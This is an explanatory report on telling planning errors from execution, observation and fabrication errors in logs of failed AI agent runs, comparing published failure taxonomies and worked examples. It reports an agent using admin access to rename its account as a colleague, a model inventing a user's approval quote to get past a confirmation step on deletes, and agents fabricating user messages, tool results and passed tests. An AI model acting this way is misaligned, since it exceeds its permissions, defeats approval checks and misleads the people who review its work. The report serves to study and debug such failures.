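# Separating planning errors from execution errors in AI agent failures

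## What do an agent's logs record, and what counts as a planning or an execution error?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by acting on a computer. It runs commands, opens web pages, edits files or sends messages, then reads the results and acts again. Agents fail often, and a failed run normally leaves a log, which is an ordered record of the instructions, the agent's written reasoning, its actions, the outputs of its tools and its final answer. Researchers call this record a trajectory, while engineers who store it with logging software call it a trace.

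People read these logs to find out why a run failed, and an old way of classifying the causes comes from psychology. An agent makes a planning error when it chooses the wrong action, given what it knows. It makes an execution error when it chooses the right action but carries it out badly, for example by passing the wrong file name to a command. The two kinds of error need different fixes. Clearer tool descriptions might stop an agent from mixing up file names, but they will do little to help an agent that is editing the wrong project.

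### How an agent runs and what the log keeps

A language model on its own only takes in text and produces more text. The software around it, called the harness, makes it an agent. At the start of a run, the harness builds a prompt from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools and the user's task. The model replies with reasoning and usually a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command or open a page. The harness runs the call, adds the output to the prompt as an observation and calls the model again. Each round is called a step. The run ends when the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on time, steps or cost.

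Commercial coding agents work this way too. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the core of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a loop of this kind with added strategies for managing context. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that these are needed because the prompt grows with the conversation, a single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, and the context window limits how many tokens (word fragments) the model can handle per call. Near that limit, a harness has to shorten the history, typically by dropping or summarising old steps.

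Definitions of an agent differ on whether it includes the harness. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) defines the agent as the model plus its harness. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) limits the agent to the model with its prompting and decoding, and counts the control loop, memory and retry logic as harness. A harness crash is therefore an agent failure only under the broader definition. Labels like "planning error" only make sense under the narrower one, because the model makes the choices and the harness follows fixed rules.

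Wang and colleagues write a trajectory as an alternating sequence x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, a₁, o₂, x₂, …, where a is an action, o is the result that the agent observed, and x is the relevant state of the agent and its environment. Logs usually contain the actions and observations, but the states are mostly missing. A log shows which files the agent opened and which pages it loaded, and a reader has to infer everything else about the system at that moment. Wang and colleagues note that most benchmarks publish how a run ended but leave out the intermediate states and the records of where each message came from.

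Other gaps depend on who made the log. Some published logs omit the system prompt, so a reader can't tell whether the agent broke an instruction or never received it. Some model providers return only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none of it, which removes the most direct evidence of what the agent was trying to do. (Even when the full reasoning is available, it may not be trustworthy.) Context management causes a less obvious gap. The log may contain a full file listing from step 5, even though the model had only a one-line summary of it at step 60. If the agent then contradicts the listing, it may not have misread anything, because the harness had already removed the listing from its context.

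### A run in which the agent renamed itself

One released log is short enough to describe in full and unusual enough to test most of the vocabulary. It comes from the benchmark in *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), which simulates a software firm with its own code host, file store and chat server. Language models play the colleagues, and the agent under test can message them for information missing from the task description. Programs award points for checkpoints, such as cloning a repository or launching a server.

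In this run, which Wang and colleagues examined, an agent using Amazon's Nova Pro model had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the address of a code repository, then clone the repository and start a server. The agent had an administrator's login to the chat. Its second browser action opened the page for managing user accounts, and seven actions later it had changed the name and username of its own account to "Alex Turner". The directory now listed two people with that name. The agent guessed an address for the repository, guessed another for the company wiki and ran two web searches. None of this worked. It then opened a direct message to a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote, "Hi Alex, could you please provide me with the repository URL".

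Alex Turner could not answer because nobody had asked him. The harness prompted the agent to continue 81 times, and each time the agent replied that it was waiting for him. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing cloned and the account still under its false name. Only two of the agent's 98 actions, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, had changed anything outside its own workspace.

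Xu and colleagues briefly describe the episode, under the label "Deceiving oneself", as a case where the agent could not find the right person and so renamed "another user". The trace shows that the agent renamed its own account. The stated motive also looks doubtful, because the agent opened the account page with its second browser action and had hardly had time to search for anyone. These are small slips in a benchmark paper, but they show how much a one-line account of a failure can lose, even when the people who ran the experiment wrote it.

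### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The standard treatment of execution errors is *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), in which the psychologist Donald Norman defined a slip as the performance of an action that the person did not intend. He worked from roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection. In one example, he means to drive to the fish store, which is on nearly the same route as his home, but he misses the turn and arrives home without fish, though nothing was wrong with his goal. His classification explicitly leaves out errors in setting goals, making decisions and solving problems.

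James Reason, another psychologist, supplied the other half, most fully in his 1990 book *Human Error*. A later chapter of his, *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, reduces the scheme to a few questions, starting with whether the person intended to act and, if so, whether the actions went as planned. If they did not, the error is a slip (a failure to carry out the plan correctly) or a lapse (a failure to remember it). If the actions went as planned but missed the goal, the error is probably a mistake, meaning the plan was inadequate.

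In Reason's medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A physician makes a mistake by using the wrong formula to adjust a kidney patient's antibiotic, and a junior doctor makes one by not adjusting the dose at all, unaware that kidney patients need it. *Learning from errors and failure in educational contexts* summarises Reason's category of mistakes as failures in selecting an objective or in working out how to reach it.

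The terms "planning error" and "execution error" come from the US Institute of Medicine's report *To Err Is Human*. According to *What do family physicians consider an error*, a comparison of medical definitions, the Institute adopted Reason's scheme and used the word "error" for both of its categories, calling them errors of execution and errors of planning.

Two of Reason's warnings carry over to agents with little change. The first is that the size of the damage doesn't indicate the kind of error, since a commonplace slip can contribute to a catastrophe in a nuclear power plant. The second is that an action can be missing because the person never planned it, forgot the intention, left it out while acting, or failed to notice its absence when checking. All four look the same from outside, so somebody who reads an agent's log and finds that it never ran the tests can't tell from the omission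 alone which one occurred.

### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers use the word "error" differently. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. Many errors never become failures because the bad state never affects the system's service. A system can also fail while meeting its specification, if the specification is wrong.

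In the renaming run, the fault is the choice to edit the account. The errors are the false entry in the directory and the agent's belief that Alex had received a question. The failure is that the user got no repository and no server. Wang and colleagues keep these levels apart in agents because a malformed tool call may be an error that the agent recovers from, whereas an unauthorised disclosure of data is a safety failure even if the final answer is good.

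The terms "planning error" and "execution error" use "error" as psychologists do, to mean something the agent did wrong at a step. An engineer would more likely call this a fault.

### Five kinds of agent error

Two categories are too few for agents. Five are in use here:

- Planning error: the goal, subtask or next action that the agent chose was wrong given the information it had. Example: the agent renames an account when it could have searched the directory.
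- Execution error: the intended action was suitable, but the agent carried it out wrongly, for instance with a wrong argument or a skipped step. Example: the agent means to close a pop-up window and clicks on the wrong element.
- Observation error: the agent misread or ignored information that was in its input. Example: an agent running a simulated vending business misreads a delivery schedule.
- Fabrication: the agent asserted a fact, tool call or tool result that nothing in its input or log supports. Example: the agent reports the result of a lookup that it never made.
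- Recovery failure: the agent did not repair an earlier error although repair was still possible. Example: the agent notices that it is going in circles and tries another link, but keeps the false assumption that sent it round.

Observation errors have their own category here, unlike in the older schemes. Reason includes a train driver who sees a red signal as green under slips and lapses, and Norman likewise counts misjudging the situation as a source of slips. That is reasonable for people, since nobody has a copy of what the driver saw, but an agent's log often contains the text of the observation, so a reader can compare it with what the agent did next. Norman also describes an error in people that resembles fabrication by language models, in which a person thinks about doing something, does not do it, and later remembers having done it.

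The five kinds cover only what the agent did. Runs also fail because the task description was defective, a tool was broken or the model provider's service went down. Classifying such a run as one of the five would wrongly attribute the failure to the agent.

The boundaries between error types are also blurry. Xu and colleagues report a task in which the agent asks Alex whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex names Chen Xinyi, and the agent declares the task finished without contacting her. This is an observation error if the agent overlooked the reply, but a planning error if it understood the reply and decided that asking had been enough. The agent's outward behaviour is the same in both cases. Wang and colleagues used instances of a language model as annotators and had to write a short decision tree for sorting errors by kind, because the annotators had disagreed without one in a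 pilot.

### Where the distinction fits agents badly

Answering Reason's questions requires knowing what the person intended. Norman could often find this out, because he wanted each slip written down right after it happened, along with what the person had been thinking. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a written plan, which only some systems produce. Wang and colleagues contrast two well-known designs. ReWOO separates planning from execution, so a reader can compare the plan with the actions that followed. ReAct interleaves reasoning with observations and chooses one action at a time. Most agents resemble ReAct, so a reader has to infer their plan from fragments of reasoning and the general direction of their actions. A reader who infers the intention from the actions alone will find few execution errors, since almost any action looks deliberate if the reader assumes a strange enough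 plan.

The same action can also count as planning or execution, depending on the level at which the reader considers it. Norman modelled action as a hierarchy in which an intention sets off component actions, each of which may have components of its own. Opening the account page, for example, is a choice of action, but it is also part of carrying out a larger aim, such as "get hold of Alex". The definitions above follow a workable convention and draw the line at the single step. Choosing the wrong next action is a planning error, and getting the details of a well-chosen action wrong is an execution error.

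The same difficulty arises in systems with a separate planner. Xu and colleagues also tested OWL RolePlay, in which a main agent delegates web browsing to a second agent. The browsing agent often ran out of steps. The main agent then revised its plan and delegated again, but the browsing agent often failed to pick up where it had left off. One could blame the browsing agent for poor execution, or the main agent for assigning tasks that needed more steps than the limit allowed.

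Wang and colleagues trace the failure in the renaming run to the agent's decision to alter the directory instead of searching it. That makes it a planning error, and it is hard to see another reading. The message to Mike Chen is harder to classify. Asking Alex was the right thing to do and the agent sent the question to the wrong person, so it looks like an execution error. But the conversation's header displayed the recipient, and the agent may have misread it. Only the reasoning just before the message could decide between the two, and only if it mentioned whose conversation the agent meant to open. The 81 turns of waiting are a recovery failure, since the agent could have looked at the header and written to the real Alex at any point. They are probably not fabrication, because the log does contain a message that begins "Hi Alex", so the agent was mistaken about a real message and had not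 invented one.

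## How do the existing taxonomies classify agent failures?

Researchers have published more than a dozen taxonomies of agent failure since 2025, and none of the main ones uses exactly the five kinds of error defined above. Researchers designed some to compare whole systems and others to test automatic debuggers or decide what to train, so they chose different categories. Several taxonomies also use "planning" and "execution" in their own ways, so the shares of planning failures in different papers usually can't be compared.

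### Sorting by phase or by module

The simplest scheme sorts failures by phase of the work. Lu, Li and Huo (2025), in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, used three phases: task planning, task execution and response generation. They wanted to know, for instance, whether a failed web-scraping task came from a bad plan or bad code. They ran three agent frameworks, each with two OpenAI models, on 34 small programming tasks, which produced 204 runs and 104 failures. Three annotators agreed on the three top-level categories at the outset, then read the logs and identified 19 narrower causes.

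The frameworks all split the job between components, with a planner that breaks up the task and a code generator that writes the program. A planning failure is therefore roughly a failure in what the planner produced. This makes the labels easy to apply, but it gives odd results in borderline cases. In one run, the agent couldn't find a value in a table because a column name contained an extra space. It tried to fetch the whole row, failed again, and kept failing until it hit the limit on rounds. Lu and colleagues classify this as a response generation failure, because that category includes "maximum rounds exceeded". By the definitions used here, it is a recovery failure. An agent that repeats the same failed subtask in a loop has made much the same error, but they classify that as a planning failure.

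AgentErrorTaxonomy divides failures by the agent's modules: memory, reflection, planning, action and system. It comes from *AgentDebug*, a 2026 conference paper whose annotated failures are from ALFWorld (household chores in a text simulation), WebShop (a simulated online shop) and GAIA (questions that need web research and tools). The purpose was to find the error at the root of a failed run and give the agent corrective feedback for another try. Such feedback is easier to write when the label identifies the faulty module. Ignoring a constraint is a planning error and a wrong parameter is an action error, which is close to the old distinction between planning and execution. The reflection category covers misjudging progress or misreading the outcome of an action. These labels can be hard to apply because many agents write their reasoning for each step as a single passage, and the annotator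 has to decide whether a false sentence in it is a memory error or a reflection error.

Two schemes for narrower uses separate planning from execution more cleanly. *BenchTrace* (2026) distinguishes strategy failures (flawed high-level decisions) from operation failures (incorrect low-level actions), with a third class for limits of the environment. *OSReward* (2026), which covers agents that click and type on a computer screen, has annotators tag failed runs with planning, action, perception or memory errors. They can tag an action error only if the plan and the on-screen target were both correct and only the low-level command was wrong, such as a click at the wrong coordinates. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) divides planning errors further into six categories.

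### Sorting by what a reader can see in the log

The most widely used taxonomy, MAST, classifies failures in systems where several agents with different roles pass messages to each other. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* to explain why these systems often did little better than a single agent. They studied seven such frameworks with six expert annotators, built the categories from 150 runs, and later labelled 1,642 runs.

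MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups. The first, about 44% of the labels, concerns specification and system design, and includes disobeying the task and repeating steps. Another 32% concern coordination between agents, for example when one ignores what another told it. The remaining 24% concern verification, where an agent stops too early or doesn't check its work properly. Most of the modes describe visible behaviour. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) describes step repetition, the most frequent mode at 15.7%, as when the agent "repeats previously executed steps without progress". An annotator can confirm that from the log without knowing why it happened. Only a few modes require judging the agent's intention, chiefly reasoning-action mismatch, in which the stated reasoning contradicts the action.

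In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) at the evaluation company Patronus AI thought MAST focused too much on reasoning and coordination and left out faults in the surrounding software. They also wanted to test whether language models can debug traces in the format that engineers' logging tools produce. Four annotators marked 841 errors in 148 traces of agents answering GAIA questions and repairing software. The researchers provoked some of these errors by giving the software-repair agent extra constraints, such as limits on output length.

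TRAIL's three groups are reasoning, system execution, and planning and coordination. The "system execution" group covers problems such as missing API keys, rate limits and server errors, which have little to do with execution errors as defined here. TRAIL puts choosing the wrong tool in its reasoning group, while this report counts it as a planning error.

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, explicitly sort failures by whether they become visible in the agent's reasoning, control flow or actions. They drew ten categories from failed runs and from earlier taxonomies, including MAST. They wanted a program to check for each category separately, so each definition had to translate into a condition on the log. They also made test data by injecting failures of known types into successful runs. In this scheme, "execution failure" has yet another meaning, a runtime error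 while a tool is running.

*TRACE*, by Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, groups agent failures into action-plan, monitoring and outcome-evaluation failures, so its top-level categories do not separate planning from execution. It analyses around 10,000 runs of seven models on four benchmarks and links each failure type to an ability that the model seemed to lack, such as self-correction or keeping track of state. This suits its purpose of identifying what training should improve, but a reader cannot tell from the label "action-plan failure" whether the plan was wrong.

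### AgentRx's test for a wrong plan

*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) labels only one step in each failed run, the first unrecoverable error. Three annotators began by marking every failure in a run and describing it in a few words. They merged the descriptions into categories until new runs stopped producing new kinds of failure, then fixed the definitions and applied them to the remaining runs. The collection grew from 115 runs, the figure on Microsoft's *AgentRx* page, to 170. The project also includes a program that looks for the responsible step automatically.

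Five of the nine categories describe something the agent did: it departed from its instructions or plan, invented information, made an invalid tool call, misinterpreted a tool's output, or formed a plan that did not match the user's intent. The other four describe the circumstances: the request lacked necessary information, no available tool could do what the user wanted, a safety filter or website blocked the agent, or a system was unreachable.

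The central distinction is whether the plan was correct. The label is "instruction/plan adherence failure" if the agent departed from a correct plan, and "intent-plan misalignment" if the plan itself was wrong. A checklist turns this into yes/no questions. For an adherence failure, the annotator confirms that the agent was pursuing the user's real goal, that it already had all the information it needed, and that it skipped, reordered or added an action where the plan or policy required something else. For misalignment, the annotator confirms that the agent's actions served a different goal or broke a key constraint because it misunderstood what the user wanted.

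Many bad plans fall between the two categories. An agent can understand the goal and still choose a way of reaching it that won't work. The checklist, if applied strictly, rules out misalignment here because the agent misunderstood nothing. The annotators seem to have been less strict. In one published example, a team's coordinating agent keeps trying to get information by email, and they label this as misalignment, commenting that email was "not good strategy".

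Adherence failure has the opposite problem of being very broad. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* describes it as the agent ignoring its own steps, but also counts departures from a company's policy or from another agent's orders. The same label would therefore cover an agent that forgets a required confirmation, which is an execution error, and one that reads the policy and decides to skip the confirmation, which is a planning error. Barke and colleagues report high agreement between annotators, with a mean Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.89 on 30 runs. This means trained people can apply the categories consistently, but the categories could still mix the two kinds of error.

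### How the categories correspond

The table sorts each scheme's main categories into the five kinds of error. The placements are approximate, and those of TRACE's three broad categories are the least certain.

| Scheme | Planning | Execution | Observation | Fabrication | Recovery | None of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues: MAST | Task derailment; failing to ask for clarification; premature termination | Reasoning-action mismatch | Ignoring another agent's input | No separate mode | Step repetition; missing or incorrect verification | No labels for blocked access or system faults |
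| Deshpande and colleagues: TRAIL | Misidentified problem; wrong tool; goal deviation; poor task orchestration | Formatting error; instruction non-compliance | Misinterpreted tool output | Text-only and tool-related hallucination | Repeated tool calls | Rate limits; authentication and server errors; faulty tool definitions |
| *AgentDebug*: AgentErrorTaxonomy | Ignored constraint; inefficient plan | Wrong format or parameter | Misread outcome; failure to recall | Hallucinated memory | Misjudged progress | Step limits; tool and environment faults |
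| Lu and colleagues: phases | Bad decomposition; unrealistic plan | Flawed code; unused tools; wrong answer format | No separate cause | No separate cause | Failed self-refinement; maximum rounds exceeded | Missing software packages; conversation lost from the context window |
| Barke and colleagues: AgentRx | Intent-plan misalignment | Adherence failure; invalid invocation | Misinterpreted tool output | Invention of new information | No separate category | Under-specified request; unsupported request; blocked access; system failure |
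| Bi and colleagues: reasoning, control flow, action | Premature or missed termination | Action mismatch; invocation issue; instruction not followed | Overlooked or wrong context | No separate category | Step loop | Insufficient context; runtime error |
| Roy Chowdhury and colleagues: TRACE | Action-plan failures | Action-plan failures | Monitoring failures | No separate category | Monitoring and outcome-evaluation failures | No separate category |

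Taxonomies often have no separate category for fabrication. Bi and colleagues classify "hallucinated progress" as a subtype of action mismatch, so a false report of success can get the same label as a badly chosen tool. Verification failures fit the recovery column only when the check could have caught an earlier error. An agent that skips a test that would have passed has still skipped a step, but it had no error to recover from.

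Wrong blame is most likely in the last column. Wang and colleagues found an example while annotating runs from Who&When, a public collection of failed multi-agent runs. In 26 of its 58 hand-crafted runs, the model provider's content filter rejected a call from the coordinating agent and the harness crashed. In nearly all of these, the experiment script then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The collection's labels attribute the failure to the coordinating agent in 4 such runs and to some other agent, mostly the web browser, in 21. Wang and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of agent behaviour has no category for this kind of event.

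One precaution is to remove system faults before classifying anything else. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) does this with a rule-based program that scans the logs, and a language model then judges what remains. It counts a tool call that the software cannot parse as a system-level error, whereas under the boundary in the table, a malformed call written by the model is an execution error by the agent.

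An under-specified request is the least certain entry in the column. AgentRx's definition suggests that the user is at fault, yet its checklist includes cases in which the agent should have asked for the missing detail but went ahead without it. If the agent could have asked, going ahead was a planning error.

The share of failures that a taxonomy misses also depends on where the failures come from. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) lists 65 types of failure, drawn from published research and from problems that developers reported on GitHub. About 63% of the GitHub cases belong to types with no counterpart in MAST. When Barke and colleagues applied their program to 1,022 of MAST's own runs, only 7.6% received a label that MAST lacks. The two results are compatible because developers report broken installations and integrations that seldom appear in benchmark logs.

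Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, grouped the failures from 27 papers into six clusters. One cluster covers faulty measurement, which is a problem with the benchmarks rather than the agents. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) instead derives a new taxonomy from each system's own logs, on the view that there is no true taxonomy to discover. This method produced 13 codes for failures tied to a role in a pipeline with several specialised agents, but none in a simpler pair of solver and verifier.

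The nine categories in *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) differ in substance from AgentRx's, although the paper describes them as AgentRx's with small changes of wording. *AgentAtlas* adds looping and unsafe trust of external content, and leaves out two of Barke and colleagues' categories, blocked access and system failure. It also usefully adds a second label for the consequence of a failure, such as a privacy leak or an unnecessary cost.

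### What the shares depend on

AgentRx's 170 runs came from four sources. In the 39 runs from τ-bench, an agent serves a simulated retail customer. Another 42 came from Flash, a system that diagnoses incidents in cloud services, and 44 came from Magentic-One, a team of agents for web and file tasks. The remaining 45 were a mixed sample from MAST's collection and Who&When.

Misinterpreted tool output was the critical error in 20.5% to 34.1% of runs, depending on the source, and adherence failure (departing from the plan) in 18.2% to 33.3%. Intent-plan misalignment accounted for 0 to 15.4% and invalid calls for 0 to 2.2%. Across all sources, this amounts to about 52 runs with misinterpreted tool output, 41 with adherence failure, 13 with intent-plan misalignment and one with an invalid call.

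Agents appear to plan well and read badly partly because of the tasks they were given. Under-specified requests account for a third of the τ-bench failures and none in Magentic-One or the mixed sample, probably because a retail agent has to draw the details out of a customer in conversation. Blocked access causes 20.5% of the failures in Magentic-One, where agents browse the open web, and none in τ-bench. Flash has no misaligned plans, but its agents follow a troubleshooting guide written by someone else, which leaves them little room to form a wrong plan. If the 21 under-specified requests were really the agent's failures to ask for details, planning errors would rise from 13 to 34.

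Allowing only one label per run also affects the distribution. Annotators marked 295 failures in the Magentic-One runs, but the distribution includes only 44, one per run. A malformed tool call normally returns an error message and the agent can try again, so even if such errors are frequent, they will rarely be what makes a run fail. TRAIL marks every error, so its shares measure a different quantity.

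The mix of failures also depends on the model. All the τ-bench runs used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and agents built on newer models may fail in other ways. Lu and colleagues saw the mix change even between two models of the same generation. In one framework, GPT-4o solved 17% of the web-scraping tasks and the smaller GPT-4o mini solved 50%. In the logs, GPT-4o would produce a valid plan and then stop, either to request another confirmation or because it refused to scrape a website. The samples are also small, so the percentages are unsteady, and a single run out of 39 changes a τ-bench figure by 2.6 points.

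### The renamed account under four schemes

The run in which an agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" gets quite different labels depending on the scheme.

MAST allows several failure modes per run. Editing the account would be task derailment, and sending Mike Chen the message meant for Alex looks like reasoning-action mismatch. The 81 turns of waiting are step repetition. All these labels are reasonable, and none has priority over the others.

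TRAIL labels each error separately and marks where it occurs in the trace. The clearest planning error in the run is opening the account page when a directory search would have been enough. TRAIL classes this as a tool selection error, which is in its reasoning group. The guessed repository address is a text-only hallucination. If the agent misread the name at the top of the chat, the message to Mike counts as a misinterpretation of tool output.

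AgentRx permits one label, for the first unrecoverable error, and in this case both the step and its label are debatable. If the error is the renaming, then by the checklist it is an adherence failure, an extra action that nobody had asked for, because the agent knew that it had to reach Alex and so did not misunderstand the user. By the annotators' practice in the email example, it would be intent-plan misalignment. But the agent could still have written to the real Alex after renaming itself, so the critical error could instead be the later message, perhaps with the label for misinterpreted output.

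Bi and colleagues also choose one error, but they pick the one whose later effects best explain the outcome, even if something went wrong earlier. The agent waited because it believed it had asked Alex, which points to the misdirected message as the error. The natural label for it is "action mismatch".

A single run can count as a coordination problem, a reasoning error, a departure from the plan or a badly executed action. Much of the disagreement is about which step to label, and better definitions of the categories would not resolve that part.

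### Symptoms and sources

A common objection to these taxonomies, especially MAST, is that their categories often name symptoms rather than causes. An agent may repeat a step because a tool keeps failing, because the harness has dropped the earlier attempt from its context, or because it misread the result. "Step repetition" fits all three cases, but each needs a different fix. Wang and colleagues found that every frequent MAST mode was associated with 4 to 11 different origins. Cemri and colleagues themselves note that similar surface behaviour can have different causes. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, cites work showing that failures often appear at a different point from where they began.

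Even a scheme meant to classify failures by cause can produce a label that points to a later event. In one Magentic-One run, the coordinating agent planned as if a PDF had been downloaded when it had not. The human label was "invention of new information." AgentRx's automatic judge instead attributed the failure to a guardrail, based on a content-filter block at step 51, long after the run had gone wrong.

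Symptom labels are still useful for comparing whole systems, which is much of what MAST was for. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) studies agents that can consult a stronger model, and applies MAST to more than 1,600 failed runs. Two ways of deciding when to consult, a method called ARIA and a simple heuristic, reached similar success rates on Terminal-Bench but failed on different tasks and for different reasons, which the success rates alone would not have shown. A model from the same family as the advisor assigned the labels, and the researchers checked 40 runs by hand, a small sample for so many labels.

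This reply seems right, within limits. A developer who changes the harness and sees step repetition double has learned something, even before finding out why. But the comparison requires that both systems be tested on the same tasks, labelled by the same procedure, and similar enough for the labels to mean the same thing. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines teams in which each agent keeps its own private context. Several MAST modes, including loss of conversation history, are defined for a shared process, so they cannot occur in these teams in MAST's sense. A score of zero on those modes therefore doesn't show that such a team has a better memory.

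## How can misread observations be told from invented tool calls and results?

An agent with a false belief can plan sensibly, act carefully and still do the wrong thing. If it wrongly believes a customer paid $80, refunding $80 is a good plan, and sending exactly $80 is good execution. The error happened earlier, when the agent formed the belief. Observation errors and fabrication are therefore neither planning nor execution errors, and an analyst who finds a bad action has to find out where the belief behind it came from. The agent may have misread the order record, or it may have invented the amount without opening the record.

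Published measurements often combine misread observations with invented tool calls and results. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses a single measure, "input hallucination", for both inventing and misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs and earlier user messages. Reviewers can usually separate these cases by checking the log, because it records which calls the harness ran and what the tools returned.

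### Four kinds of invention

An agent can invent a tool, an argument, a call or a result, and each leaves a different mismatch in the log.

A reader can find calls to tools that don't exist by comparing the name in each call with the list of tools the harness gave the model. The harness normally rejects an unknown name, so there is often an error message too. The check is harder when the agent writes the call as ordinary text, because the harness never treats it as a call. *AgentAM* (2026), which describes an agent for metal 3D printing, includes a test with the tools disconnected. In 80.4% of runs the agent wrote a tool call as text, and in 62.9% it stopped there, so the user would have received markup instead of an answer. Searching for the markup finds only these cases. Under a neutral prompt the markup disappeared, but 90% of the answers to 505 requests for model outputs still gave predictions,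 verdicts or recommended settings.

An agent can also call a real tool with made-up arguments. To detect this, a reader can trace each value back to an earlier message or tool output, allowing for values that the agent calculated. Anthropic found one such case in its internal use of Fable 5.1, when a destructive operation required the user's explicit approval and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written, "Bypass limit for deletes please". Values that closely resemble real ones are harder to classify. In a few other cases, the model used the wrong top-level domain in the address of an internal resource. That is an execution error if the model was copying the real address from its input, and a fabrication if it was guessing.

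Some agents claim calls they never made, such as by saying that the tests passed when the log contains no test command. To catch this, a reader of the log can list the agent's claims about past actions and look for a matching event before each one, including in the logs of any helper agents. The same check works for claims about what other people said or did. Fable 5.1 was once counting consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It reset the counter, claiming that a user had told it "well done Claude!", but it had made up both the message and the user's name.

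Finally, the call may be real and the result invented. To check, the reader searches the tool outputs for each figure in the answer and recomputes any totals. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, automated this. Their program flags an answer if none of its main values appears in any tool output, and it recalculates sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent retrieved. It wrongly rejected some correct answers when a task asked for a derived value, such as a total converted to another unit. Their earlier version, which asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated, did worse. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 39 were correct and 46 were wrong.

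### Misread, dropped and lost information

An agent has misread an observation if it states something that contradicts its input, which a reader can check by comparing the two. Dropped information is harder to spot. For example, an agent might use the price in a record but ignore the "non-refundable" flag next to it. The agent has said nothing false, so the reader has to start from its action and ask which facts in the input should have changed that action.

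Misreading and inventing can be hard to tell apart. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) describes a banking tool that reports the status "ok" but returns "#Zx!!" where the balance should be. An agent that answers "$4,182.30" has invented a result, while one that answers "#Zx!!" has mistaken noise for a value. The second is an observation error under the definitions used here, because the text was in the agent's input. The paper counts both as fabrication, along with reading missing data as zero.

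In a long session, each summary of the history can also leave out details about why a fix failed or how a component behaves, according to OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑6 Astra*. Ignoring such a detail is an observation error only if the detail was still in the prompt, perhaps thousands of lines back, so diagnosing the failure requires the exact prompt the model received at that step.

Newer harnesses complicate this a little. With Astra, Codex can keep notes and search its earlier context windows. If an agent could have looked up an old test result but didn't, it arguably made a planning error, even though the result was no longer in its prompt.

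### A decision procedure

The reader starts from the bad action and writes down the belief it depended on, such as "the order record shows that the customer paid $80", then asks four questions.

1. Does the claim match a recorded event, such as a call, a result or a message? If not, it is a fabrication, and the reader goes straight to question 4.
2. Was the information in the model's input at that step? If not, the harness probably removed it. A value that the agent made up to fill the gap is still a fabrication.
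3. Was the information correct? If not, a tool or a person misled the agent, and the agent made an observation error only if it ignored a sign of the problem elsewhere in its input. If the information was correct and the belief contradicts it, the agent made an observation error.
4. Would the next action have been suitable if the belief had been true? If so, the false belief is enough to explain the action. If not, there is also a planning error, or an execution error if the agent's reasoning named the right action and the call did something else.

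The procedure also works for made-up tool arguments, because an agent that passes order number 4417 to a tool is implicitly claiming that some message or result supplied that number.

### One wrong refund with three causes

Suppose a customer writes, "I sent back the $80 headphones from order 4417, please refund me." The shop refunds whatever the customer paid. The order record gives a list price of $80, a discount of $20 and a payment of $60. In three separate runs, the agent refunds $80.

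| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls before the refund | Opens the order record | None | Opens the order record |
| Agent's reasoning | "The record shows they paid $80" | "I checked the record and they paid $80" | "They paid $60, but I'll refund the list price for the trouble" |
| 1. Does the claim match a recorded event? | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2. Was the information in the input? | Yes | Skipped | Yes |
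| 3. Was it correct? | Yes, and the belief contradicts it | Skipped | Yes, and the belief agrees with it |
| 4. Was the refund suitable if the belief was true? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Label | Observation error | Fabrication | Planning error |

The customer could receive the same money and the same message in all three runs. Run B would pass a simple search for the number, because "$80" appears in the customer's own message. Only the missing lookup reveals the fabrication. The agent needed that lookup, so a reviewer could reasonably label skipping it as a separate error, but the fabrication is the agent's claim to have done it.

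Small changes to the log would change the labels. If the reasoning in run C had been "refund $60" and the call had still contained 80, the agent would have made an execution error. If the record had wrongly listed a payment of $80, the agent in run A would have read it correctly, and the error would be in the shop's data. The procedure depends heavily on the written reasoning. Without it, runs A and C look identical, and run B looks like a skipped lookup with no sign of a false claim.

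### How often do agents invent tools?

Older models often invented tools. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote a question for each of 296 tools that only that tool could answer. They then withheld the tool, offering the model either no tools or one irrelevant tool, and used a language model to judge the replies. With no tools on offer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, invented one in 34.8% of replies. The rate rose to 90.2% after reinforcement learning on tool tasks in which the model had to reason before acting, but only to 41.4% after the same training without the reasoning step. Training on school mathematics, with no tools involved, also raised the rate.

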